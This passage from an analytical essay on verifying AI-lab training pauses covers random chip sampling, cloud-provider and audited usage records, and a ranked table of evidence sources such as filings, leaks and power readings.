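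The sample can be small. If a run uses a share p of the lab's chips, the probability that n randomly chosen chips all miss it is:

chance of missing the run = (1 − p)^n

A pretraining run on 50,000 chips would use 2.9% of a fleet of 1.74 million, the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025. A random sample of 103 chips would miss the run 5% of the time, so if inspectors found no trace of pretraining on any of them, they could be fairly confident that the lab had not been doing a run of that size.

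The main weakness is that inspectors need a complete list of chips. If the lab left a tenth of its fleet off the list, it could hide a 50,000-chip run on the 174,000 unlisted chips, and inspectors would miss it even if they checked every listed chip. A complete list is hard to compile because labs rent chips from several companies and in several countries. Chipmakers would also have to build the recording system and protect it from tampering, and the records would have to prove what a run was without exposing the lab's methods.

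Cloud companies could provide an easier check because they already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Lennart Heim and other researchers have proposed giving them a formal role in keeping records and verifying their customers' claims. But a bill for rented chips doesn't show what the lab used them for. The company renting out the chips may also be a competitor, as SpaceX is to Anthropic.

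The audited fortnightly reports that Dean and Larsen propose would be more informative about a pause, since labs would divide their chip-hours by purpose. The reports would rely on the labs' own categories, though, so an auditor would have to check that jobs labelled as safety research were not capabilities research. Combining the reports with the cloud company's records would make cheating harder, because those records would establish the total and the auditor would only have to check how the lab had divided it.

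### Which sources to trust

The table ranks the sources by how well they would show whether a given lab has stopped a given kind of training, assuming the pause lasts a few weeks.

| Rank | Source | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Embedded evaluator who has checked job records | Which run stopped, and when | Depends on the lab's permission; no example so far |
| 2 | Specific past event in a company filing | That the lab delayed or stopped something | Rarely identifies the work; deters exaggeration poorly |
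| 3 | Detailed statement by the lab | Which work stopped, and sometimes when | The lab chooses the wording and the timing |
| 4 | Staff remark or leak with its own source | That something has changed | Vague; a rival may be the source |
| 5 | Fast power readings at a known site | Whether a large pretraining run is active | Tested only in simulation; outsiders lack the meters |
| 6 | Pretraining loss and capability scores | A stall of many months | Too slow and noisy for a short pause |
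| 7 | Accounts, cloud contracts, satellite images and token counts | Almost nothing about a short pause | Chips stay rented and usually stay busy |

A company filing is more credible than a detailed post because a false statement in a filing is riskier for the company. But the post is often more useful because it may name the work that stopped. An analyst should look for both and check that they agree, as Anthropic's two accounts of its delay roughly do.

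The order also depends on the kind of training. Fast power readings might show a stop in pretraining but could easily miss one in RL. For RL, outsiders would depend almost entirely on the lab's statements, its staff and any evaluators inside the lab. If a stop lasted six months, loss curves, capability scores and the split between research and customer costs in the company's accounts would become much more useful.

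An analyst who suspects a lab of lying should give its statements less weight than leaks and physical measurements. An invented pause would be hard to keep secret, because many researchers would know that their jobs were still running, and California now protects employees who report dangers. The remark at Black Hat in August showed how easily staff reveal a real slowdown. A lab that exaggerates a real pause is less likely to be caught than one that invents a pause, because the researchers whose work did stop would have nothing to contradict, and few of their colleagues would know what share of the company's chips that work had used.
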